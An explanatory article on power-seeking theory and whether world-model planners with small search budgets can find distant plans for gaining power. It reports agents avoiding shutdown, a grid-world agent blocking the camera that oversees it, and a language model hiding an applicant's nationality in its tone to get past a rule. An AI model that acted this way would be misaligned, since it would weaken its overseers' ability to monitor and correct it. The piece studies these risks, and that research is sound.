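# Limited search and distant plans for gaining power in world-model planners

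## Background: power-seeking by agents that find the best plan

In the study of AI risk, power-seeking means acting to become better able to achieve many kinds of goals, for instance by gathering money or computing hardware, or by staying switched on. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that very different final goals call for much the same intermediate steps, so a capable agent might collect resources and resist shutdown even though nobody gave it power as a goal. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits it into the claims that power would help with a wide range of goals and that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it. The second claim doesn't follow automatically from the first. An agent might care more about other things, as Thorstad objects, or it might never find the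 plan that gains the power.

The second possibility matters most for agents that choose their actions by searching through possible plans with a limited amount of computation.

### Planning with a world model

Such an agent stores its knowledge in a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. Its objective is a separate formula that scores predicted states. To choose an action, the agent runs candidate action sequences through the world model, scores the states they lead to, and acts on a sequence with a good score. Yann LeCun proposed a general design along these lines in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a world-model module that predicts future states, a cost module that turns them into a single number, and an actor module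 that looks for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

A robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) works this way. Its developers trained the world model on about 62 hours of robot video, with no labels for the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded. The goal comes in only afterwards, as a picture of the desired scene. The planner gives a sequence of $T$ actions, $\hat a_{1:T}$, the score

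$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T}; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $s$ is the arm's current position, $z$ encodes the current camera image, $P$ is the world model's prediction of the encoded scene after those actions, and $z_g$ encodes the goal picture. A low score means that the predicted scene resembles the picture. The number $T$ is the planning horizon, the number of future steps a planner simulates before it scores a plan. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new image and plans again, a routine that engineers call receding-horizon control.

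When the objective is separate from the world model, engineers can change what an agent does without changing its predictions. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, did this with a simulated ball in two rooms joined by a doorway. They left the world model unchanged and fitted a small correction to the way the planner measures distance to the goal. Success rose from 54% to 98% of 50 test cases. Under the original measure, heading for the doorway could make the score worse before it got better. If the planning horizon ended before the score improved, the necessary first moves could look worse than moves that achieved nothing. The experiment tested navigation and did not measure power, but a plan for gaining power can easily follow the same pattern, worsening the score at first and improving it later.

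The *V-JEPA 2* robot's plan is formally defined as the action sequence with the lowest score, but its planner only approximates that sequence. It samples some sequences, shifts the sampling toward the better ones, and returns an average after a few rounds. The result is good compared with the sequences it tried, but a much better one may exist that the search never came near. This hardly matters for a two-step plan with 5 possible actions per step, which has only 25 candidates, but a ten-step plan has 9,765,625. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives this exponential growth as one of two reasons why world-model planners struggle with long tasks. The other is that prediction errors accumulate. A planner's search budget, the number of candidate sequences it may evaluate (or, for some planners, gradient steps it may take) per decision, limits how much of that space it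 can cover.

### Markov decision processes and POWER

The best-known theorems about power-seeking concern the best plan, however hard it would be to find, and do not model the search for it.

Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

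Rewards arrive at different times, so the model needs an exchange rate between sooner and later. This is the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. In the textbook notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the return from time $t$ onward is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% as much. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every state. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is that highest return starting from state $s$, with the reward of $s$ itself included.

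Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this machinery to define power. (Turner and colleagues published the final version at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021.) A state's POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, measures how well an optimal agent does from that state on average over many possible reward functions:

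$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front converts the total into something like a reward per step, because the total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

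Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, then has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbour and stay there has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With $n$ such choices one step away, POWER is $n/(n+1)$.

The definition assumes optimal play, so it gives odd results for agents that can't play optimally. Turner and colleagues note in an appendix that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They suggest replacing the optimal policy in the formula with the policy the agent would actually come up with for each reward function. In their example, one branch of an environment leads to two end states that are easy to reach. The other branch leads to three, but two of those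 each require a single correct action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. The branch with three has more POWER under the original definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error would in practice have more control on the branch with two. The appendix doesn't include a theorem about what such agents do.

### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

For every state, including being switched off, some reward function makes that state the best one to be in. A general claim about power-seeking therefore has to be about most reward functions, but there are infinitely many, so "most" can't be defined by counting them. Turner and colleagues instead group each reward function with all the versions made by shuffling which states receive which rewards, and call this group its orbit. They say that most reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many functions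 favour the first option as favour the second.

The running example is a small environment in which an agent has three actions. Going left leads to a few states, while going right leads to states that allow everything the left side allows and a little more. The third action leads to a shutdown state that the agent cannot leave. Formally, the set of futures on the right contains a copy of the set on the left, meaning that swapping the labels of certain pairs of states turns every left-hand future into a right-hand one.

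The proof swaps the rewards of the paired states. If left is strictly better under a reward function, right is strictly better after the swap, because the rewards that made left attractive are now on the right. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

Turner and colleagues use this argument to prove that, at every discount rate, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal and tends to lead to states with more POWER. The symmetry is hard to satisfy because the routes have to match as well as the destinations. Another of their theorems has weaker requirements, but applies to agents that maximize average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to letting $\gamma$ go to 1. Rewards collected along the way don't affect this average, which depends only on where the agent settles or which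 loop of states it keeps repeating. If one group of such final situations contains a copy of another group, and neither shares states with the remaining options, optimal agents tend to end up in the larger group.

Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. Agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid it because it is only one of all the final situations they could end up in.

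Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of motion but discarding the score. In the position they consider, going left leads the player into a ghost and then to a "game over" state that never changes. Going elsewhere keeps thousands of final situations within reach. For most ways of shuffling rewards over the game's states, a player that maximizes average reward therefore does not go left, even though most of these reward functions do not resemble the real scoring. The result requires the player to be extremely patient. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a post under Turner's online name, restricts it to the limit where the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

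In that limit, the length of a plan does not matter. In *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner considers an agent that will end up in the shutdown state unless it acts to prevent this. Prevention is then optimal for most farsighted agents, "no matter how complex the preventative action". An optimal policy includes the complex action by definition, but the theorem does not address whether a real planner would find that action.

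The theorems also don't imply that optimal agents always head for the state with the most POWER. In TurnTrout's example, someone can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career with the option of college afterwards. Trade school has more POWER because it keeps all three careers open. But if every way of assigning rewards to the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal in two-thirds of cases, because trade school would only delay the two careers that require college.

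Turner and colleagues state that their results cover optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. They note that most real-world tasks are only partly observable, and that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but leave showing this to future work. Turner later did some of that work for non-optimal decision procedures. They also concede that counting every permutation equally is a choice, since designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling. Turner has since become more critical, and in May 2023 he added a note to a follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons included that reward functions are not goals and that real-world policies are not optimal.

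### Discount rate and planning horizon

"Farsighted" can refer to an agent's discount rate, which is how much it values the future, or to its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. The theorems use the first sense. When a commenter on the *Clarifying* post confused the two, TurnTrout replied that his theorems assume the agent computes the optimal policy for its discount rate, and that "farsighted" means something different for an agent that can only compute policies within $k$ steps of its current state.

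Both quantities appear in the formula for receding-horizon control in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018). With $r_k$ for the reward at simulated step $k$, the planner looks for the actions that maximize the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H\, \hat v(s_H)$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards gradually, while the horizon $H$ cuts them off. Anything that happens after step $H$ can influence the choice only through $\hat v$, an estimate of how good the state is where the simulation stops. If that estimate carries no information about what happens after that state, the method is only local, whatever $\gamma$ is.

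A patient agent can have a short planning horizon. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) models an investor and a trustee who play a repeated game. The players value later payoffs as much as early ones (the discount rate is 1), but they plan only 0, 2 or 7 steps ahead. For agents built on language models, *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) bounds the loss from a short horizon. If a planner looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps and treats all later rewards as zero, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to $H/(k+1)$. The worst case occurs when the important rewards lie just beyond those $k$ steps.

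Discounting can keep an agent from reaching a goal even when its search is perfect. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) includes an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end. The goal is reachable, but the plan with the lowest discounted cost may never reach it.

### The door example

A made-up example helps separate these effects. An agent has 5 actions at each step. Within two steps it can reach any of three end states, where it stays. One exact sequence of 10 actions opens a door, and any wrong action along the way leads to one of the three near end states instead. Behind the door, one more choice takes the agent to any of 100 further end states. Only end states carry reward, each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and delay does not reduce the reward. The route through the door is a distant power plan,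 meaning a long sequence of coordinated actions that leads to a state from which the agent can reach many more outcomes.

An optimal planner goes through the door whenever the best of the 103 end states lies behind it. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so this happens in 100/103, or 97%, of reward draws. The rewards needn't come from a uniform distribution. For any 103 different rewards, 97% of the ways to assign them to end states put the highest one behind the door. This is a small example of the counting argument of Turner and colleagues. The 97% figure holds only if no end state gets special treatment. An agent whose objective singles out one of the three near end states has no reason to open the door. The starting state's POWER is 103/104, or about 0.99, with the door and 3/4 without it.

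If rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, and the three near end states are exactly two steps away and the far ones eleven, opening the door is optimal only when the best far reward, multiplied by $\gamma^9$, still exceeds the best near one. The probability of that is $\frac{100}{103}\gamma^{27}$, so an optimal planner opens the door in 74% of draws at $\gamma = 0.99$ but in only 6% at $\gamma = 0.9$. The original example leaves out discounting so that it can't explain why a planner stays on the near side.

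A short horizon has a stronger effect. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 again, and the planner has a horizon of five steps, no estimate of what lies beyond it, and a rule of taking the shorter route when two plans tie. It can check all 3,125 five-step sequences and correctly identify the best of the three near end states, but it will open the door in 0% of draws. With a horizon of eleven steps, the far rewards count only for plans that begin with the one right ten-action sequence out of 9,765,625. A plan with nine right actions and one wrong one still ends in one of the three near end states.

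## How sampling and gradient planners search

With a horizon of eleven steps, the planner in the door example can score the route through the door, but only if its search finds that route. World-model planners mostly use one of four search procedures: random shooting, the cross-entropy method, MPPI or gradient descent. In their usual form, all four are flat planners, meaning they search directly over the agent's basic actions at one time scale.

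### Random shooting

Random shooting draws a fixed number of action sequences from a probability distribution, called the proposal distribution. It runs each sequence through the world model, in a simulation called a rollout, and returns the sequence with the best score. The method needs no derivatives and is easy to program. But a badly centred or overly broad proposal distribution can waste most of the rollouts on unpromising sequences, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

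The draws are independent, so an early success doesn't make later draws more likely to resemble it. But random draws rarely find a rare plan. If the planner draws 9,000 sequences, a common budget in 2026, and picks each action in the door example uniformly at random, the chance that at least one sequence opens the door is about 0.09%.

The other three procedures use the scores of earlier candidates, or the slope of the score, to decide which plans to try next. This helps only if plans close to a good plan also score fairly well. In the door example they don't, so the scores don't help the planner find the door.

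### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method changes its proposal distribution as it goes. Reuven Rubinstein published it in 1999 as a general optimization technique. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used it to plan with learned models, because their system learned faster with it than with plain random shooting. One round goes as follows:

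1. Draw a batch of action sequences from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the plan.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its cost, where a low cost means a good score.
3. Keep the $K$ cheapest sequences, called the elites.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the elites, and start again from step 1.

For each number in the plan, the refit is

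$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} a^{(j)}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\left(a^{(j)}-\mu_{\text{new}}\right)^2$$

where $a^{(j)}$ is the value of that number in elite $j$.

A made-up case with a one-number plan $x$ shows what can go wrong. The cost is $(x-1)^2$, except that any $x$ between 3 and 3.5 costs −1. The best plans lie in that narrow band. But $x = 1$, with a cost of 0, is a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves although a very different plan is better. The search starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and draws six plans:

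| Plan $x$ | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4.84 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

With $K = 3$, the elites are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. This round lowers each draw's chance of landing in the band from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 22 million. More rounds will narrow the Gaussian further around $x = 1$, so the search has in effect finished after six samples.

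One lucky draw would have changed this. If the first sample had been 3.2 instead of −1.2, the elites would have been 3.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and each draw in the next round would have had about a 6% chance of landing in the band. Such luck is rarer for longer plans. If a plan needed two independent numbers to fall in such a band, each first-round draw would have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of succeeding.

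Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, measured how much the first round matters, using a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated cheetah. The search drew its first 256 candidates as usual, but the researchers picked the 32 elites by how the candidates scored when executed in the simulator, not by the model's predictions. The three remaining rounds used the model as usual. The final plan scored better than that of an ordinary search from the same candidates in all 12 combinations of task and separately trained model. A real planner can't do this, since the true scores aren't available in advance, but the experiment confirms that one early choice of elites can steer the rest of the search.

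Implementations differ in which sequence they return. Cai and colleagues keep the lowest-cost sequence found in any round. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes returning the mean of the final Gaussian, which may be a sequence the planner never tried. The paper also notes that the method is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum when the cost has several local minima, and that it gets harder to apply as the action space grows. Some implementations set a minimum standard deviation. Cai and colleagues use 0.05, which keeps the search from narrowing to a single sequence but would still be too small for it to reach the band in the example.

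### MPPI

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, keeps every sample but gives the worse ones less weight. It comes from optimal control theory, where *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) replaced a calculation that runs backwards in time with an average over forward simulations. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used MPPI to drive a one-fifth-scale car fast around a dirt track.

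The planner starts from a nominal sequence $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$, its current plan. It makes $K$ copies, adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon_t^{(k)}$ to every action, and runs each copy through the model to get a cost $J^{(k)}$. The update, which *Sampling at Scale* (2026) gives in an equivalent form, is

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-J^{(k)}/\lambda)}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}\exp(-J^{(r)}/\lambda)}, \qquad u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\epsilon_t^{(k)}$$

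The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour samples with low cost. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the sample with the lowest cost gets almost all the weight, and when it is very large, the result is close to a plain average of the samples.

With the six draws above, a nominal plan of 0 and a temperature of 0.5, MPPI moves the plan to 0.89. Its noise stays as wide as before, so it doesn't close in on the first good region the way the cross-entropy method does. But averaging can put the plan between two good regions. If 3.2 again replaces −1.2, the new plan is 2.61, which has a cost of 2.6, compared with 1 for the old plan. Another round from there would probably find the band.

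Williams and colleagues show that the update would be globally optimal, in an information-theoretic sense, if the planner could compute the weighted average exactly. On this view, apparent local optima come from using too few samples. This sense of "optimal" includes a penalty for straying from a reference distribution, so it doesn't simply mean the plan with the best task score.

Ito, Honda and Wasa (2026), in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, worked out how strongly MPPI holds on to its nominal plan when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. Even with infinitely many samples, one update moves the plan only part of the way to the best one. For a one-number plan the fraction is

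$$\kappa = \frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \frac{2m\sigma^2}{\lambda}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m$ measures how steeply the cost rises around the best plan. If $s$ is 0.1, the plan moves 9% of the way, and if $s$ is 9, it moves 90% of the way.

Wider noise therefore lets the planner move further from its old plan, but it also wastes samples, because most of them score so badly that they get almost no weight. Ito and colleagues derive an upper limit on the effective share of samples. For a plan of $n$ numbers with the same $\kappa$ for each, the limit is $(1-\kappa^2)^{n/2}$. With ten numbers, that is 96% when the update moves 9% of the way ($\kappa = 0.09$) and 0.025% when it moves 90% of the way ($\kappa = 0.9$). In the second case, 9,000 samples would be equivalent to at most about two effective ones. A quadratic cost has only one minimum, so the pull towards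 the old plan is not caused by local optima, and any local optima in a harder problem would be an additional obstacle.

### Gradient descent through the model

A world model made of neural networks is usually differentiable, so software can calculate how the predicted cost would change if each action changed slightly. A gradient planner starts with some action sequence $a$ and repeats

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a J(a)$$

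where $J$ is the predicted cost and $\eta$ is the step size. Adam, a widely used variant, adapts the step for each number in the plan to the gradients it has seen so far. After a fixed number of steps, the planner returns the sequence it has reached.

In the one-number example, a planner that starts at 0 moves right until it reaches 1, where it stops because the slope is zero. The band between 3 and 3.5 doesn't affect the slope at 1. The usual remedy is to start from many places at once. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) uses Adam to improve 300 sequences in parallel for 10 steps, then executes the one that scores best. A start only has to land on a slope that leads down to the good plan, which is much easier than landing on the plan itself. In the example, a start at 3.7 would slide left into the band if the steps were small enough. The door example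 has no slope that leads to the good plan.

Gradients also become less useful over long rollouts. The effect of the first action on the final state is a product with one factor for every simulated step. Over 25 steps, a small change shrinks to 0.4% of its original size if each step reduces it to 80%, and grows about 95-fold if each step enlarges it by 20%. The planner also computes these factors at the states the model predicts, and *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) warns that this makes gradients sensitive to errors that accumulate from step to step. Sudden changes, such as a hand touching an object, can make gradients biased or very noisy. These results come from robotics, but if gaining power takes many steps, the first actions of the plan would have the least reliable gradients.

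### Replanning from the previous plan

Receding-horizon control repeats the search as the agent moves. Chua and colleagues execute one action before planning again, while Maes and colleagues execute the whole plan, 25 time steps in their experiments. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a wrong model because the agent never commits to a long prediction. But the horizon still limits each search, and *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) describes planners with short horizons as extremely myopic when rewards are rare.

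MPPI planners usually start each search from the previous plan. They drop the action just executed, shift the rest of the plan forward by one step, fill the empty last place with a default action and use the result as the new nominal plan. This technique, called a warm start, saves a lot of computation because a single update per time step can be enough. Williams and colleagues call it key to their controller's performance.

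The drawback is that each search stays near the previous one. Ito and colleagues prove that, with little noise at a fixed temperature, MPPI nearly repeats its old plan and fails to stabilize a system that is unstable without control. This failure remains even with infinitely many samples. Williams and colleagues met a related problem when a strong disturbance made the old plan useless. They reserved under 1% of the samples for control sequences centered on zero instead of on the old plan. This lets the car recover, but it only adds a second small region to search.

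Although a warm start makes a distant plan hard to find, it can also help the agent carry out the plan once found. Suppose random shooting does find the way through the door, and the agent takes the first of the ten actions. A planner that then starts afresh has about a 0.5% chance of finding the other nine again in 9,000 new draws. A planner that keeps the rest of its old plan as a candidate will normally continue with it, since that plan still has the best score it has found.

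### Budgets and hardware

Williams and colleagues' car ran 1,200 simulations, each covering 2.5 seconds, 40 times a second. That already required about 4.8 million model calls per second, which a graphics processor handled by working on the samples in parallel.

LeWorldModel (Maes et al.) has a learned world model with only 15 million parameters. Its cross-entropy planner draws 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best 30. It runs for 30 rounds on a task of pushing a T-shaped block and 10 rounds on the others, or 9,000 and 3,000 rollouts per decision. Each plan covers five groups of five actions. Planning takes less than a second.

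Sommer and Schilling compared planners on the same kind of world model with similar budgets. The cross-entropy method and MPPI each got 9,000 rollouts per decision, while Adam got 3,000 forward passes through the model and 3,000 backward passes to compute gradients. One test was a two-room maze like the one Mylonas and Spyropoulos used. This task is non-greedy, meaning that to reach the goal, the agent must first move away from it as measured by the planner's score. When the goal was 25 steps away, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 84% of cases, MPPI in 71% and Adam in 95%. At 100 steps, the figures fell to 13%, 20% and 24%.

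Limited search only partly explains that fall. The planners still looked just 25 actions ahead, and they scored plans by a distance that takes little account of the wall. When they instead scored plans by a learned estimate of the remaining travel time, with the same budgets, all three succeeded in around 70% of the 100-step cases. Sommer and Schilling took their budgets from earlier work and didn't measure how success changes with the number of rollouts.

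A planner can also search poorly with a large budget. On a task where a robot arm has to move a cube to a goal 25 steps away, MPPI succeeded in 56.7% of cases with its 9,000 rollouts. An arm that did nothing succeeded in 56.0%, while the cross-entropy method and Adam both reached 74%. Sommer and Schilling report a single temperature setting for MPPI, so its low score may reflect poor tuning more than a weakness of the method.

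Each rollout takes far more computation in a large world model. Amigo and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 12 hours of data from a four-legged robot whose task was to push a cube into a goal. When they tried planning directly with the model, they saved time by cutting its image-generation steps from four to one and running only one round of the cross-entropy method per action. Real-time control still needed at least 16 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors to run 128 rollouts in parallel. Those 128 rollouts are about a seventieth of the 9,000 that a small model allows, though the small model had no comparable deadline.

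Computing gradients through a model of this size takes even more resources. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model of a humanoid robot, one backward pass through a 16-step rollout took 1.5 seconds and 45.6 gigabytes of memory, while the robot needed a new command every tenth of a second. Amigo and colleagues measured these figures for training, but a gradient planner would need a similar pass for every update to a plan. They instead trained a policy inside the world model so the robot could act without searching.

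A model that could predict the effects of acquiring money or computing hardware would presumably also have to be large. If this extrapolation from robots holds, such a planner could run relatively few rollouts per decision on any given hardware.

### Adding gradients to the cross-entropy method

A planner can miss a good plan for two reasons, which Cai and colleagues call search error and ranking error. In search error, the model would give a better plan a lower cost, but the search never reaches that plan. In ranking error, the model gives lower costs to plans that turn out worse in reality. If an agent's model correctly predicts where a distant plan for gaining power leads, and the result scores well under the agent's objective, then missing that plan is a search error. Gradients from the model can reduce only search error, because they are computed from the same predictions that cause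 ranking error.

Cai and colleagues tested whether gradients do this better than extra samples. Their planner ran four rounds of the cross-entropy method with 192 samples each. In every round it copied the 8 best-scoring sequences, improved each copy with two gradient steps, and added the copies to the pool before choosing the elites. The comparison planner used the same amount of computation for sampling alone, which allowed 248 sequences per round, counting one gradient evaluation as three rollouts. The test covered 52 trained models of TD-MPC2, an existing system that plans with a learned model, on 32 simulated movement tasks.

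On ten of the models, gradient refinement raised the total reward per episode by an average of 67.8 points (95% confidence interval 31.9 to 103.6). The largest gain was for a simulated running dog, whose reward rose from 599 points to 762. On the other 42 models, the average gain was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 3.4), and reward fell on some of them.

Before this comparison, Cai and colleagues had chosen the ten models whose predicted cost improved most with refinement in an earlier test. Nine of the ten controlled dogs or humanoids, whose three-step plans contain 114 and 63 numbers respectively. This fits the idea that sampling misses more when plans have many dimensions, but the study can't separate the effect of dimensions from that of other features of these bodies. The predicted improvement was also a poor forecast of the actual gain, with a rank correlation of only 0.16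 across 24 models not used to develop the measure.

Refinement lowered the predicted cost on 51 of the 52 models, but outside the group of ten, the refined plans earned almost no extra reward on average. Refinement also raised the median computing time per decision from 8 milliseconds for sampling alone to 41, because gradient steps have to run one after another.

The planners in this study planned three steps ahead and relied on a learned estimate for everything after that, so the results don't show whether gradients could find a distant plan. The design makes it unlikely that gradients would reach a very different plan, since each gradient step starts from a sequence that sampling has already found and changes it only slightly.

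## The view that a small search budget hides distant power plans

A planner can only choose a plan that its search has reached. On one view, this makes world-model planners less likely to seek power than the theorems of Turner and colleagues suggest. The plans that gain the most power are long and need many actions to fit together, and a small search rarely finds them.

The view is mostly an inference from planning research on robots, mazes and simulated blocks, which makes no claim about power. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, identifies no societal consequences that need special mention. Extending such results to power assumes that plans for gaining power are hard to find for the same reasons as the plans in those tasks.

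### Plans longer than the horizon

The planner in the door example never opened the door with a horizon of five steps, although it could check every five-step plan. More samples can't reveal a benefit that comes after the horizon, because no sample extends that far. Horizons are short in practice. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) lists horizons from 3 steps for a simulated walker to 25 for a maze, with 200 to 300 candidates in each round of search.

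*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) treats a short planning horizon as a safety feature, which is probably the closest anyone has come to arguing that limited search protects against power-seeking. The paper describes an agent that acts forever but plans only $N$ steps ahead in its world model. Such an agent never starts a plan to build new capabilities if the benefits would come only after $N$ steps. This makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret, and mistakes in how the reward function scores the far future matter less. If people had to fight the agent, they could also exploit its short-sightedness. The argument would hold even if the agent always found the best $N$-step plan, so it doesn't depend on a small number of samples.

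*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of the horizon made this kind of difference in a small grid world. An agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can push one of the two blocks in front of the camera and then score with both. The agent delivered a single block as intended when the horizon was one step, but blocked the camera when the horizon was longer. The researchers computed the agent's policy with value iteration, which works through every state of the grid, so poor sampling can't explain the difference.

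Disabling a camera is closer to gaining power than anything in the planning experiments, but the horizon in this study is part of the training method, not of a search at decision time.

The study also shows how the protection can fail. The one-step agent completed its task only because the researchers added a second reward, an estimate of how useful each action would be later. In another experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. When Farquhar and colleagues based the estimate of later usefulness on what happened after a frozen model completed the task, the trained model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its text.

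In a world-model planner, the estimate $\hat v$ of value beyond the horizon plays a similar role. If it is learned from experience in which gaining power led to high reward, the planner could favour the first steps of a plan to gain power without ever simulating that plan to the end.

A short horizon also won't stop an agent from gaining power gradually if each step raises its score. For example, an agent that scores states by how much money is in an account needs no foresight to collect money.

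People also take comfort in an agent's goal having a short time span, which is different from the agent having a short planning horizon. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a model that cares only about its reward within an episode of less than six months, and so has no incentive to support a takeover that would take longer. The report warns that anyone who relies on this has to make sure the limit holds. A model that instead wants a certain number in a database never to be edited would have a reason to keep power indefinitely.

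### The odds of sampling a rare plan

With a long enough horizon, a planner can score a distant power plan, but its search still has to produce one. Suppose a planner draws $N$ independent action sequences and returns the best. Let $S$ be any set of plans, and let $p$ be the chance that a single draw falls in $S$. The best draw can only be in $S$ if at least one draw is, so

$$\Pr(\text{best of } N \text{ is in } S) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np.$$

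This bound holds for every scoring rule. Even a perfect score can't select a plan that isn't in the sample.

In the door example, $p$ is $5^{-10}$, or about 1 in 9.8 million. An even chance of finding the plan would take about 6.8 million samples, roughly 750 times the common budget of 9,000. Each extra action multiplies the number of sequences by five, so at the same odds, doubling the budget lengthens the plans the planner can find by only $\log 2/\log 5 \approx 0.43$ actions.

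| Actions needed to open the door | Chance with 9,000 samples | Samples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 2,200 |
| 6 | 44% | 11,000 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 271,000 |
| 10 | 0.09% | 6.8 million |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 21 billion |

When reaching the door takes a few more actions, the planner goes from almost always finding it to almost never finding it. If gaining power takes dozens of exact steps, no realistic increase in random sampling would be enough to find them.

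But these numbers hold only if exactly one sequence opens the door. If 1,000 different ten-action sequences opened it, 9,000 samples would include at least one of them about 60% of the time. There are many ways to make money or obtain computing hardware, so $S$ could be large even if each plan in it is rare.

The bound also covers only one decision. An agent that waited at the starting state and drew 9,000 fresh samples ten times a second would have even odds of finding the plan after about 75 seconds. The agent in the door example can't keep retrying like this, because its first wrong action soon leads to an end state. A real agent might have the same opportunity for months.

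### Search without partial credit

The cross-entropy method and MPPI use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so the bound for independent draws doesn't cover them. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound that does cover them, for tasks in which all wrong plans score the same.

In their setting, a plan is a list of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, which makes it a point in an $m$-dimensional cube of volume 1. Somewhere in the cube is a hidden target plan, equally likely to be anywhere. Plans within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target succeed and have a cost of 0, while all other plans have the same positive cost. The planner may ask for the cost of $n$ plans, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, and then outputs a final plan. The chance that any of these $n+1$ plans succeeds satisfies

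$$\Pr(\text{success}) \;\le\; (n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions.

The proof starts with the planner's random numbers fixed in advance. Until a query succeeds, the planner gets the same answer every time, so its choices don't depend on where the target is. It therefore works through a fixed list of $n$ queries and a final plan, and succeeds only if the target lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of these $n+1$ plans. The points within $\varepsilon$ of any one plan fill at most $c_m\varepsilon^m$ of the cube, so the $n+1$ balls together fill at most $(n+1)c_m\varepsilon^m$. Since the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, the chance of success is also at most $(n+1)c_m\varepsilon^m$. This bound holds for every choice of random numbers, so it also holds on average.

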